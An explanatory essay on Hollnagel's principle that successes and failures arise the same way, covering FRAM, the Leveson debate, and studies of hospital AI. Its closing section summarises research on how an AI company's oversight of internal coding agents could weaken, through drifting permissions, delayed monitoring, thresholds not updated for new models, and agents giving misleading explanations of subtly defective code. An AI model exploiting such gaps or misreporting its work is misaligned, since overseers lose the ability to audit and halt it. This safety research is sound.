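# Hollnagel's equivalence of successes and failures, and its use in AI safety

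## What the principle says and how FRAM uses it

The equivalence of successes and failures is a principle in safety research developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* states it most briefly as "things go right and wrong in basically the same way". A nurse who gives the right drug and a nurse who gives the wrong one may well have worked in the same hurry, with the same small departures from the written procedure. Hollnagel holds that different outcomes alone are no reason to look for different kinds of process behind them. The principle is the first of four behind his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a way of modelling how people, organisations and technology get work done together. Researchers have since used FRAM to study AI tools in hospitals and coding agents inside an AI company.

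Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, his short guide to the method, sets the principle against what he calls the "hypothesis of different causes". On that hypothesis, successes come from a system working as designed, and failures come from a malfunction: a broken part, a skipped step, a careless operator. Hollnagel infers the hypothesis from what safety managers do. After an accident they look for whatever failed, then remove it or make it less likely to recur. This "find and fix" routine makes sense, he argues, only if the thing they remove played no part in the good outcomes. If the habit that preceded the accident also preceded a thousand uneventful days, removing it changes those days too. (The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson denies that her profession thinks this way; Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Hollnagel's picture of it a strawman.)

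Hollnagel's wordings vary in strength. Sometimes he says only that different outcomes do not prove different processes, which is hard to dispute. Elsewhere he claims that good and bad outcomes do arise in much the same way, which needs support from facts about work. This stronger claim has exceptions by his own account. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) accept that some adverse outcomes come from failures and malfunctions, but they think combinations of ordinary variations in performance are a more frequent source.

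### Where the idea came from

The oldest authority Hollnagel cites is the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1905 that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources" and that we can tell them apart only by their success. Mach was writing about individual minds, so Hollnagel takes a considerable step when he applies the remark to organisations.

Hollnagel's own version of the principle is older than FRAM. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review he co-wrote, traces it to his 1983 reflection on "human error". There he argued that any explanation of people's errors must also explain what they do correctly by "the very same mechanisms", since they act correctly most of the time.

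In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel credits David Woods of Ohio State University with the slogan "failures are the flip side of successes". Woods began to develop resilience engineering between 2000 and 2003, in response to several NASA accidents, according to Ohio State University's *Woods, David*. This branch of safety research studies how organisations keep working under changing and unexpected conditions. Its first book, published in 2006, took up the slogan. The phrase "flip side" can mislead by suggesting that success and failure are opposites, but Hollnagel later explained, on a web page called *Resilience Engineering*, that nobody had meant to propose a binary universe.

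FRAM developed alongside the new field. Hollnagel first described it in 2004, when the acronym stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model". Discussions among early users persuaded him that it was a method, not a model, and that it suited complex work in general, so he kept the acronym but changed what it stood for. His book on the method followed in 2012, and *Safety-I and Safety-II* in 2014. Patriarca and colleagues found that by August 2019 aviation was by far the most common field of application.

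### Safety-I and Safety-II

Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for the common view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. Safety-II is his alternative: safety means as many things as possible going right. The two sound like the same quantity counted from opposite ends, and in a sense they are. What changes is where the safety manager looks. Suppose an activity fails once in 10,000 attempts. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that regulators demand reports on the one failure, and that agencies, databases and conferences exist to study it, while almost nobody examines the other 9,999 cases. (Hospital care fails far more often, by their figures, harming a few percent of inpatients and perhaps as many as ten percent, but success is still the normal case.)

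They say Safety-I assumes that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each part is bimodal, meaning that it either works or has failed. They accept bimodality for technical components but reject it for people and organisations, and so for any sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations and technology work together. An engineer can check whether a pump meets its specification, but neither "working" nor "failed" describes a ward sister who is covering for two absent colleagues and managing somewhat differently from yesterday.

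Hollnagel also distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is work as procedures and managers describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. In the PSNet interview, he gives the example of nurses who are required to take computers on trolleys everywhere they go but cannot take the trolleys into rooms with patients in sterile conditions. The nurses cannot follow both instructions, so they find ways around the requirement. Hollnagel and colleagues mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and argue that staff who tried to follow all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt.

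On this account, work gets done in large part because people depart from procedure, so a manager who suppresses these departures to prevent failures will also suppress some successes. The white paper still recommends that hospitals use this way of thinking alongside their existing methods.

### The four principles

The equivalence principle describes a pattern, and the principle of approximate adjustments explains it. Written procedures never fit the conditions exactly. A colleague may be ill, a tool may be missing, or two requests may arrive together, so people adjust how they work. They lack the full information and time they would need to adjust perfectly, so their adjustments are approximate. These adjustments are usually good enough, partly because the people around them know what to expect and compensate, but occasionally they are not.

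Hollnagel calls the choice people face here the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Effort that goes into preparing and checking an action is not available for carrying it out, so nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness. For example, a pharmacist with a queue at the counter reads each prescription once instead of twice. Erring towards efficiency risks doing the wrong thing, but Hollnagel (2010) notes in his slides that erring towards thoroughness may leave too little time to act. In the PSNet interview, he also argues that people have to be thorough now if they want to be efficient later.

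Hollnagel observes in *Invisible Trade-Offs and Visible Consequences* that people make these trades all day and stop noticing them because the trades help the work go well. An investigator who finds the pharmacist's single reading after an accident is therefore likely to think it unusual, though it probably happened forty times that morning.

So far this explains small mishaps but not disasters, because one person's rough adjustment is rarely bad enough to cause a disaster. Hollnagel calls the ordinary differences in how, when and how precisely people do a task its performance variability, and he holds that the variability of a single task is seldom large enough even to count as a malfunction. But when the variability of several tasks combines, the effect can be out of proportion to any of them. He calls such outcomes emergent, by which he and his colleagues mean that an analyst cannot explain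 them by taking the system apart and tracing the causes back to a faulty piece. Some of the conditions that mattered may have been brief, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments over resources that day. Those conditions have gone by the time anyone investigates, so the investigator has to reconstruct them.

Functional resonance is meant to give analysts a usable way to think about how things combine badly. In physics, small pushes at the right frequency can build up a large swing. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, gives the example of soldiers marching in step across a suspension bridge. Hollnagel's analogy is that everyday variations, each too small to notice, can coincide and reinforce one another until the result is obvious. They can also cancel out, as when a careful colleague catches an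 unclear instruction. Stochastic resonance involves random noise, but Hollnagel calls his version functional because people behave, and respond to each other, with some regularity. An analyst who knows these regularities can look for places where variations might combine. The analogy is loose, because a standard FRAM model has no frequencies and no equation of motion.

### How a FRAM analysis proceeds

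In an invented example, three flatmates eat together on Thursdays. One writes the shopping list, another shops on the way home, and the third cooks.

The analyst starts by listing the functions, the units of activity that the work requires, and names each with a verb phrase such as "to write the list", "to buy the ingredients" or "to cook dinner". Hollnagel's rule is breadth before depth, so the analyst covers the whole activity roughly before going into detail on any part of it. The description should be of work-as-done, so the analyst talks to the people who do the work. The guide's sample questions are about what these people take for granted, how time pressure affects them and what they do when something is missing, and none are about errors.

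Next come the aspects of each function, of which FRAM has six.

| Aspect | What the analyst records | For "to buy the ingredients" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | The list, sent by text message |
| Output | The result | Ingredients on the kitchen counter |
| Precondition | What must already hold, without itself starting the function | The shop is open |
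| Resource | What the function needs or uses up as it runs | Money, goods on the shelves |
| Control | What steers the function, such as a plan, a rule or other people's expectations | The household's habit of buying the usual brands |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and the order of events | Cooking starts at half past six |

The analyst does not have to fill in all six aspects every time. But Hollnagel warns that a model with only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart, and the interesting dependencies often involve the other aspects.

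A consistency rule then expands the model. Any aspect of one function must be the output of another, and every output must feed into another function. In Hollnagel's teaching example, preparing a pot of instant noodles, the function "to wait" has a time aspect of two to three minutes. Nothing in the model supplies that figure at first, so he adds "to read the instructions". In the flat, goods on the shelves require another function, "to stock the shelves".

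The rule would take in the whole economy if the analyst applied it without limit, so the analyst sorts functions into foreground and background. Foreground functions are those whose variability might affect the outcome under study. Background functions are those the analyst assumes will stay steady throughout the activity, and they mark the edge of the model. Here, the three flatmates' tasks are foreground and the shop's restocking is background. These labels describe a function's role in this model, and they can change if a function assumed to be steady turns out to vary.

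The analyst then describes how each output varies. The simple version uses two scales, timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). Precision is relative to the recipient, who can use an acceptable output after some adjustment but has to check or interpret an imprecise one first. The variation may start inside the function (a tired shopper), in its surroundings (a crowded shop) or in what an earlier function passed on (a vague list). By default, FRAM treats technology as stable, people as varying quickly and widely, and organisations as varying slowly but widely.

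All three flatmates take shortcuts. The writer lists "curry paste" without a brand because the shopper knows which one they buy. The shopper swaps anything out of stock for the nearest equivalent without ringing home. The cook does not read the labels on jars of ingredients she has used for years.

One Thursday the shop has no jasmine rice. The shopper takes basmati, the cook opens the paste and tips it in, and dinner is on the table at seven. If the shopper had phoned home and waited for an answer, they would have eaten at eight.

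The following week, a friend with a shellfish allergy is coming. The writer knows about the allergy, but also knows that their usual paste contains no shrimp, so they put "curry paste" on the list as always. This time the shop has run out of that paste, and the shopper takes a jar from beside the empty space. This one contains shrimp. The cook sees that it is curry paste and adds it to the dish, and the friend has an allergic reaction and is taken away in an ambulance.

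Nobody worked differently on the second Thursday. An investigator who wants a failure can certainly find one in the unread label, but the cook had left the label unread before every good dinner too. What changed was an empty shelf and a guest. (The story is made up to fit the principle, so it illustrates the claim and is no evidence for it.)

In FRAM the analyst would trace this through the couplings, the links that arise wherever one function's output is another's input, precondition, resource, control or time. The general model contains only potential couplings. To study a particular evening, the analyst makes an instantiation, a version of the model that shows which couplings were active and how each output varied. On the bad Thursday, the short list left the choice of jar to the shopper, and the swap mattered because the cook did not check. Each shortcut removed something that could have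 absorbed the effects of the one before it. A cook with ten spare minutes and the habit of reading labels would have damped the variability. The instantiation also shows that "to stock the shelves" should have been a foreground function, because the shop's stock varied.

Unlike in an ordinary investigation, an analyst studying an accident first models how the activity goes when it goes well, and then asks how this occasion differed. For a planned procedure, the analyst looks for functions with many couplings. In one of Hollnagel's models, for example, checking a patient's identity has five couplings to earlier functions and three to later ones. Having that many couplings is a reason to examine the function more closely, but it does not show that the function varies in practice.

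The last task is to decide how to damp the variability that leads to unwanted results and strengthen the variability that leads to wanted ones. The flatmates could ban substitutions, which would have saved the friend but also spoiled the earlier dinner. This illustrates Hollnagel's complaint about find and fix. Alternatively, they could write "no shrimp" on the list when the allergic friend is coming, and have the cook read the label on any jar she does not recognise. Both measures take a few seconds and still let the shopper improvise over rice.

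Standard FRAM does not give a probability that the friend will fall ill or that an aircraft will crash. Hollnagel calls it "more qualitative than quantitative", which he attributes mostly to the lack of an accepted way to express variability in numbers. Researchers have built extensions that produce figures, some by running a model many times with random variations, but ICAO cautions that such figures can be hard to obtain and to compare with those from other methods. ICAO also considers FRAM time-consuming even for practised users, and better suited to systems already in operation than to those that are still concepts.

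## Whether successes and failures do arise in the same way

Hollnagel's argument for the equivalence principle is roughly that people always have to adjust their work, and that their adjustments are approximate. In his account, the same adjustments usually turn out well, but occasionally several combine badly and cause an accident without any malfunction. He concludes that anyone who wants to explain an accident needs to study ordinary work too.

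### The premises

Aviation is a hard test for the claim that people must adjust, because so much of the work follows published procedures. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. It compared each flight's track with the published arrival route. Only 12.4% of flights kept within 300 feet of the route's altitude restrictions and within a mile of its centreline. The tracks do not reveal why the others strayed, and some crews may have been avoiding storms. The NASA team also questioned 12 tower controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven said they did so every day. (The researchers had first given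 the controllers a talk on resilience engineering, which may have coloured the answers.)

It is close to a truism that limited resources make adjustments approximate, but the NASA report gives a nice example of such an adjustment. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range. They choose when to do this, which means guessing how long they have left and fitting the check around their other tasks. In 980 departures from Barcelona, nearly half the crews made the check at the same right-angle turn, where they joined the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots there can see the queue ahead and have little navigating left to do.

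The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that the same adjustments usually succeed. If people adjust all the time, they were also adjusting before the accident, but not necessarily in the same way. A nurse might take small shortcuts on most nights and a large one on the night a patient is harmed. Whether the adjustments are the same is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between an operating theatre and a railway depot. The NASA team think behaviour and outcome probably have a "strong positive correlation", but they object to judging the behaviour by the outcome, since crews sometimes take risks without having an accident, and sometimes act well and have one anyway.

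Leveson, Hollnagel's harshest critic, largely agrees with him that accidents can happen without a malfunction. She holds that most problems in today's complex systems come from interactions among components and not simply from the failure of individual ones. In hospital laboratory work, for example, she thinks the hardest adverse events to prevent are those caused by flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician.

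### What "the same way" can mean

In 2020 Leveson called Safety-II "a giant step backward" and complained that Hollnagel offered almost no examples or citations for his claims. In a 2026 paper on health care, she asks what "happen in the same way" could mean. If she forgets to turn off a tap, she writes, her kitchen may flood, but her car will not get a flat tyre. This example does not refute Hollnagel, because he compares the good and bad outcomes of one activity and does not claim that all accidents are alike. But her complaint about vagueness is fair, because he could mean at least three things.

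Hollnagel could mean that the same kinds of act, such as hurrying, improvising and relying on colleagues, lead to both success and failure. He could mean, more specifically, that the same act can end well or badly as conditions change, as taking the nearest jar did for the shopper in the curry example. Or he could mean that the two cases don't differ at all until the outcome arrives.

The claim that nothing differs beforehand between a success and a failure is false. If one Thursday ends with dinner and the next with an ambulance, something must have differed beforehand, even if the only differences were an empty shelf and a guest. Hollnagel doesn't need this claim, because functional resonance explains the difference by how the variations happen to combine. His premises support two weaker claims, that the same kinds of act precede both outcomes and that a single act can lead to either.

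Leveson considers a charitable interpretation, that successes and failures share one general set of causes, but she thinks this amounts to saying that causes have effects. However, it also implies that no special class of acts causes accidents. An investigator could refute that by finding acts that often precede accidents and hardly ever occur otherwise.

Her counterexample is that a driver who brakes in time avoids a collision and one who doesn't has a collision, so the safe and unsafe results happen in different ways. She is clearly right about the braking. But the late driver may have been glancing at a phone, which drivers also do on many trips that end safely. According to *Investigating speed-safety association*, distraction contributes to about 80% of crashes in the United States and 65% of near-crashes, so it is common even when the driver avoids a crash. A near-crash is still an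 emergency, though, so settling the question would require a comparison with uneventful driving. An investigator who stops at "did not brake in time" has found the difference closest to the crash but still doesn't know whether anything else about the drive was unusual.

Leveson also sees no reason for investigators to spend time on how things usually go right. She says they already knew that before the accident, because "we trained people or designed devices to do those things". This is convincing for brakes but much less so for people. A designer who assumed that flights keep to the published arrival route would have been wrong about seven flights in eight.

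### Learning from success

A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release more toxic waste at the same time. Leveson uses this case to show that more things going right need not mean fewer accidents, which is a serious objection to Safety-II's definition of safety. If "right" includes meeting production targets, more things going right may come with more harm. If "right" just means "without an accident", the definition is no longer false, but a manager learns nothing new from it. The objection doesn't refute the equivalence principle, which is about how outcomes arise and works with any definition of harm. The same operators taking the same shortcuts could produce a clean day or a leak.

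Leveson's point about overconfidence is more troubling for Hollnagel. When people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary, although the risk was there all along. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a patient received a massive overdose. Leveson attributes the overdose to a design flaw together with changes over time in how the operator worked. The case partly supports Hollnagel, because treatments that looked the same could succeed or fail. But the machine had a flaw, so the case doesn't show that accidents can happen without one, and someone who had watched the earlier treatments might well have been reassured by them.

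*How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning* (Holbrook, 2021) describes a similar case at NASA. During a spacewalk in July 2013, water collected in an astronaut's helmet and moved towards his face, where it could have suffocated him. Investigators found that water had got into helmets before and that staff had come to accept it as normal. When it happened on the previous spacewalk, the flight control team blamed a leaking drink bag, but the suit had already failed. Harmless outcomes had misled people, as Leveson would expect. Holbrook concludes that the warning signs were present in everyday work but nobody understood them well enough. Both lessons apply here. Ordinary work did contain the evidence, but to recognise it, someone would already have had to be asking how water might get into a helmet and what it could do there, which is the kind of question analysts ask when they use Leveson's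 hazard analysis.

### The nurse and the missing drug

One of the real cases Leveson describes supports the equivalence principle better than anything she quotes from Hollnagel. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. A conventional review would have named the omission as the root cause. But the nurse had never given the drug before similar operations, and leaving it out had never hurt anyone. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug.

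Nobody had told the nurse about the drug, because physicians and nurses had never needed to discuss it when handing over a patient. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving it, the doctor was also confused about this, and everyone assumed that someone else had given it. There was no procedure for checking. Investigators applied Leveson's method only after the third occurrence.

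The same act had two outcomes because the operation changed. Leveson describes the case as a set of missing controls, because the hospital introduced a new procedure without changing the handover, the record or the assignment of responsibility. Both descriptions are true, and both count against blaming the nurse. Leveson's is more useful to the hospital because it identifies what to change. A manager who had only the equivalence principle would learn that the omission was normal, but would still have to work out why normal practice had become dangerous.

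### Why accident reports are not enough

Suppose that 1 shift in 10,000 at a hospital ends in an accident, and reviewers find that staff took a particular shortcut in 90% of the accidents. Whether this counts against the shortcut depends on how often staff also take it on shifts without accidents, which accident reports don't record.

In a million shifts there are 100 accidents, and staff take the shortcut in 90 of them. If staff also take it on 88% of the other 999,900 shifts, about 880,000 shifts include the shortcut, and the accident risk on those shifts is about 1.02 in 10,000, barely above the average of 1 in 10,000 for all shifts. If staff take it on only 10% of the shifts without accidents, about 100,000 shifts include it, and the risk on those is about 9 in 10,000.

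| Normal shifts with the shortcut | Accidents per 10,000 shifts with it | Accidents per 10,000 shifts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 0.11 |

The accident files would be identical in all three rows, so only data on normal work can distinguish the rows. Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability*, a 2026 blog post about software, compares the usual practice to studying lottery winners' habits to learn how to win, when even more losers have the same habits. Its author knows of no technology company that studies its normal work as Safety-II recommends.

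In *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, Khattabi, Ros and colleagues (2026) propose that hospital reviewers who find a departure from policy use electronic records and other operational data to establish whether it was an exception or the norm. They call this prevalence-indexed analysis. In their invented example, a nurse gives the wrong drug after skipping the required second check. If records show that 40% of high-risk drugs on the unit are given without a documented second check, the omission is not particular to one nurse, and reviewers should ask whether the check is workable as written. They warn that records show what staff documented, which may differ from what they did, so reviewers should also observe the work and talk to the people involved.

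The proposal is sensible, but "normal" should not be taken to mean "harmless". If skipping the second check were the shortcut in the table, the 40% row would apply, and the accident risk would be about thirteen times as high when staff skipped it. That would still be only an association, because staff might skip the check mostly on understaffed shifts, and the understaffing might be what causes the accidents.

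A high prevalence also doesn't settle what to do. The nurse in Leveson's case left out the drug every time, so prevalence could not have distinguished the harmful omissions from the harmless ones, yet the new operation required the drug. Leveson rightly calls Hollnagel's case against constraining variability an overgeneralisation. Airlines keep cockpit doors locked even though a locked door occasionally does harm, as when a Germanwings co-pilot shut out his captain and flew into a mountain. A constraint should be judged by how much trouble it causes on ordinary days, and a locked door causes very little.

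### Evidence from railways and cockpits

Researchers have come closest to testing the principle statistically by asking whether accidents and near misses have the same causes. The idea that they do, called the common cause hypothesis, goes back to H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial accidents. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, tested it on 240 incidents at one British rail company. She sorted the incidents into those that killed or injured someone, those that only caused damage, and near misses, then assigned them 750 causes from a list of 21 factors. Only three factors, knowledge-based errors, training and procedures, differed significantly in frequency between the groups. Wright concluded that the hypothesis has "qualified support".

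The test could easily have missed modest differences, because 750 causes spread over 21 factors and three groups come to about twelve per combination. The incidents also came from two kinds of source, management reports and a voluntary reporting scheme, and people may not look for the same causes in each. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later Dutch study of trains that passed signals at danger, was more favourable, finding the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

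Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, used 16 French reports of serious near misses to map the factors that contributed to each event and those that protected against something worse. They too found support for common causes, but they suspect that accidents, near misses and normal work may differ in the direction of the relationships among the factors. That would fit Hollnagel's view fairly well, since FRAM is used to find problems in the links between functions, but it is only a suggestion from 16 reports.

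All three studies have the same limitation as evidence for the equivalence principle. Something has already gone wrong in a near miss, so the finding that near misses resemble accidents does not show whether either resembles ordinary work.

Holbrook and colleagues did include ordinary flights. They took 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach to landing, which airlines treat as a warning sign, and 500 that were not. An algorithm learned to recognise earlier states that tend to lead to excess speed. Some of the flights without excess speed had also entered such states and then left them. In one, the crew selected an unusually high speed and then lowered the setting, after which the aircraft slowed and the predicted risk fell sharply. In another, the aircraft was gaining speed in a steep descent until the pilot slowed the descent.

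These flights show that crews can get into the same kind of trouble and still land normally, though two examples are too few to tell us much about how often this happens. The flights also partly support Leveson. The good flights differed from the bad ones because somebody made a correction in time, as in her example of the driver and the brake pedal. The method also makes sense only if flights that end too fast tend to look different beforehand.

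Holbrook has also calculated a much larger ratio, of more than 157,000 flights kept safe by pilots for every accident attributed to human error. Airlines made 244 million jet departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. By an earlier industry estimate, pilots step in to manage a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and other researchers implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents. These figures give about 48.8 million flights kept safe by pilots and 310 accidents attributed to human error. The 48.8 million is extrapolated from the 20% estimate, and many of the malfunctions would presumably not have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing. The ratio is a good reason to collect data on successful flights, but it cannot show that what pilots do on those flights resembles what they do before a crash.

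One incident report in the same slides bears more directly on that question. A crew were briefing each other on a possible runway change when their aircraft descended below 24,000 feet, and they stopped the descent only after another 400 feet. Holbrook codes the report for desirable anticipation, because the crew were preparing for what might come, and also for distraction, which seems to have come from the same briefing.

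Whether Safety-II reduces accidents is a separate question, and there is even less evidence on it. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, groups Safety-II with two related movements and finds that no peer-reviewed study shows whether their propositions are valid or whether they reduce injuries. He also says that they have no new practical methods, although his own article describes FRAM. Cooper calls his article a position paper, and he mainly objects to programmes that companies and regulators have adopted without evidence that they work. Those programmes could fail even if successes and failures do arise in the same way, because people can know that a shortcut is normal without knowing how to make it safe. The older approach also has a weak record, at least in hospitals. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, observe that despite major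 investment in patient safety, relatively few evaluations show a convincing reduction in harm.

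## FRAM studies of AI in hospitals and inside an AI company

Someone who designs a machine to take over part of a job needs to know how people do the job now. FRAM can help them find out, even if nobody has shown that Safety-II reduces accidents. Researchers have used it this way for drug pumps in intensive care. Others have since applied it to the coding agents that AI companies use internally, to see whether ordinary work could gradually weaken the safeguards.

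### Infusion pumps in intensive care

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Normally a doctor prescribes the drug, and a nurse loads and programs the pump. An autonomous pump could take over some of the nurse's work, such as checking the prescription and adjusting the rate as the patient's condition changes. In the University of York's project *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a team examined how to establish that such pumps are safe. They studied the clinical system more than the device, and used FRAM alongside two other methods of analysis.

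Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) report their FRAM work in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*. From September 2018 to May 2019, they held workshops roughly once a month about one intensive care unit in the English Midlands. Staff from the unit, with backgrounds in nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia, explained how they worked and demonstrated the pumps. The resulting model has 38 functions, and the team paid most attention to those where practice varied most.

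Ideally, the doctor writes a prescription before the nurse gives the drug. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it down later. Two nurses should hear a spoken order for a high-risk drug. When a continuous infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse may continue it in anticipation of an order. After either adjustment, the nurse has the extra work of making sure that the paperwork follows.

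Nurses also have to adapt how they give the drugs. A very ill patient may need 10 to 20 infusions at once but have few places where a line can enter a vein, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses may run one infusion faster than normal to make room for another. They may use an entry site that shows early signs of infection if delaying an urgent drug would be worse. Even "critical drugs first" is not a reliable rule, because a nurse may sensibly give a less important drug first if it takes little time.

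A second nurse is supposed to check each infusion before it starts, but that means leaving their own patient, which nurses are not supposed to do. In practice the check ranges from a methodical review to a brief confirmation. Sometimes it comes after the drug has started, and sometimes nobody does it. Furniss and colleagues found that nurses decide largely by how uneasy they feel about the drug, the patient or the colleague.

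An engineer who worked only from the written procedure might build a pump that won't start without a prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this "could be disastrous in urgent cases". Mark Sujan, a member of the team, describes some less obvious losses in his chapter of Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age* (2023). A pump that replaces the second nurse's check also removes an occasion for teaching and discussion. Nurses use their time at the pump to see how the patient is doing, and they might lose that opportunity too. The unit had already noticed that staff became worse at calculating doses by hand after it introduced pumps that did the calculation. An autonomous pump would also need good data, but electronic patient records are often incomplete. Spoken orders presumably make this worse, because they would leave the record most out of date in an emergency.

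The FRAM team deliberately left out failures and did not judge any adjustment as good or bad. This kept them from dismissing a quick double check before they understood the reason for it. But the study therefore cannot show whether patients come to harm more often after a quick check than after a thorough one. It describes normal work and does not test the equivalence principle. It also covers only one unit, where nobody tried an autonomous pump, so the warning about prescriptions is a plausible but untested prediction.

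Sujan's other example shows why measuring an AI tool's accuracy is not enough. A Danish company developed a system to help ambulance call handlers recognise cardiac arrest. In a retrospective evaluation with data from Copenhagen, the system recognised 84% of cases and the call handlers 75%. But in a randomised trial, the system's support did not improve call handlers' recognition. The trial result alone doesn't explain why. Finding out would require studying what call handlers do with the alerts.

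### Harm from healthcare AI

For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 40 people who develop, manage or regulate healthcare AI, rather than studying a single tool or ward. He analysed the sources of risk under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and fail to know) and cultural. He also used these headings to describe patterns of resilience that may counter the risks. This only slightly resembles Hollnagel's equivalence of successes and failures, because a risk and a pattern of resilience can both be cultural without arising in the same way.

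His later work concerns what a health service should do when AI may have harmed a patient. Macrae (2026) sets out four challenges for hospitals in *Systemic AI Safety*, a framework that accompanies an article: detecting that an AI system contributed to harm, getting data that may be spread across several organisations, explaining how technical and human factors combined, and deciding who is responsible for improvements. The framework consists of questions for health organisations to answer, so it contains no estimate of how often AI causes harm.

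Macrae's questions cover continuous monitoring as well as reports from staff and patients, so the data would not be limited to accidents. His framework does not use FRAM, but an investigator who already had a FRAM model of how staff normally use a tool could compare the harmful case with it.

### Coding agents inside an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them internally as coding agents, which write code, run commands and can work on a task for hours. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM and two other methods to study how a company could lose control of such agents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assume the company already has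 safeguards, including automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what agents can access.

The company in the study is generic. The researchers had no inside access, so they reconstructed its working arrangements from laws, research and what developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Their model therefore describes work-as-imagined, as they acknowledge, although FRAM is meant for work-as-done. This is a serious limitation. The York team learned about drugs given before a prescription because people from the unit were in the room, and an AI company's safety framework is unlikely to mention anything comparable. (A few such details do get out. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark that developers "often auto-approve some code changes and simple commands".)

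The model has six functions, four in the foreground and two in the background.

| Function | Who or what carries it out | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Instructions range from precise to vague, and approvals from careful to automatic |
| To generate and execute code changes | AI agent and the software that runs it | Code ranges from correct to subtly defective, and the agent's explanation from accurate to misleading |
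| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks, human reviewer and release tools | Review ranges from close examination to quick approval |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Automated monitors and human analysts | Risk scores can be wrong or late |
| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | Steady, by assumption |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Steady during a single task, but not over months |

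The researchers had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's.

Code integration matters most in this model because the reviewer has to accept or reject a change based on four sources: the developer's pull request (a package of proposed changes), the agent's code with its explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. Other functions have as many links or more, but this decision determines whether the code enters the codebase.

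The risk score may well be missing when the reviewer decides. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after an agent's session ends, and OpenAI reports a 30-minute delay before review. A reviewer who approves a change after ten minutes has decided without the score, even though every part of the system worked as intended.

### Four ways the safeguards could weaken

Carlucci and colleagues asked what would happen if several functions were merely acceptable at the same time. They used a language model to help find links between functions and suggest possible patterns, which may have skewed what they considered. They discarded two patterns. In one, information leaked out through side effects of an agent's work, which they found unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, decay in the control infrastructure, turned out to be ordinary software quality management.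 They present the remaining four patterns as candidates and have not observed any of them in a real company. None of the four requires an agent that is trying to escape control.

They call it correlated control drift when a company's safety settings loosen together. A manager grants an exception to a permission rule to unblock a project. An analyst removes a monitoring rule that has never caught a real problem. Pull requests multiply while the review rules stay the same, and nobody revises the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each of these is reasonable at the time. The monitoring rule looks like a waste of time because it has never caught anything, but a rule against a rare event would have the same record.

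The danger is that all these decisions respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines, tiresome false alarms and growing trust in the agent, and so they all reduce the margin of safety. Suppose a hypothetical company has four safeguards, each of which independently misses 10% of dangerous changes. One dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard loosens until it misses 20%, the number rises to 16 in 10,000. But if they also come to miss the same changes, it could reach 2,000 in 10,000. Someone who inspected each safeguard separately would see only that its miss rate had doubled.

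The researchers had to move policy-setting from the background to the foreground, as with the shop's restocking in the curry example, because it is the function that drifts.

A model upgrade can create a similar gap overnight. One team makes a better model available to colleagues, who start using it. The monitoring team's alert thresholds still fit the old model, perhaps because nobody has yet seen enough of the new one's behaviour to adjust them. Monitoring that was adequate the day before may now miss things. As with the nurse and the missing drug, normal practice stayed the same while the work changed. This pattern is less typical of functional resonance than the others, because a single large change causes most of the harm. A company could also deal with it fairly simply by making new monitoring a condition of release.

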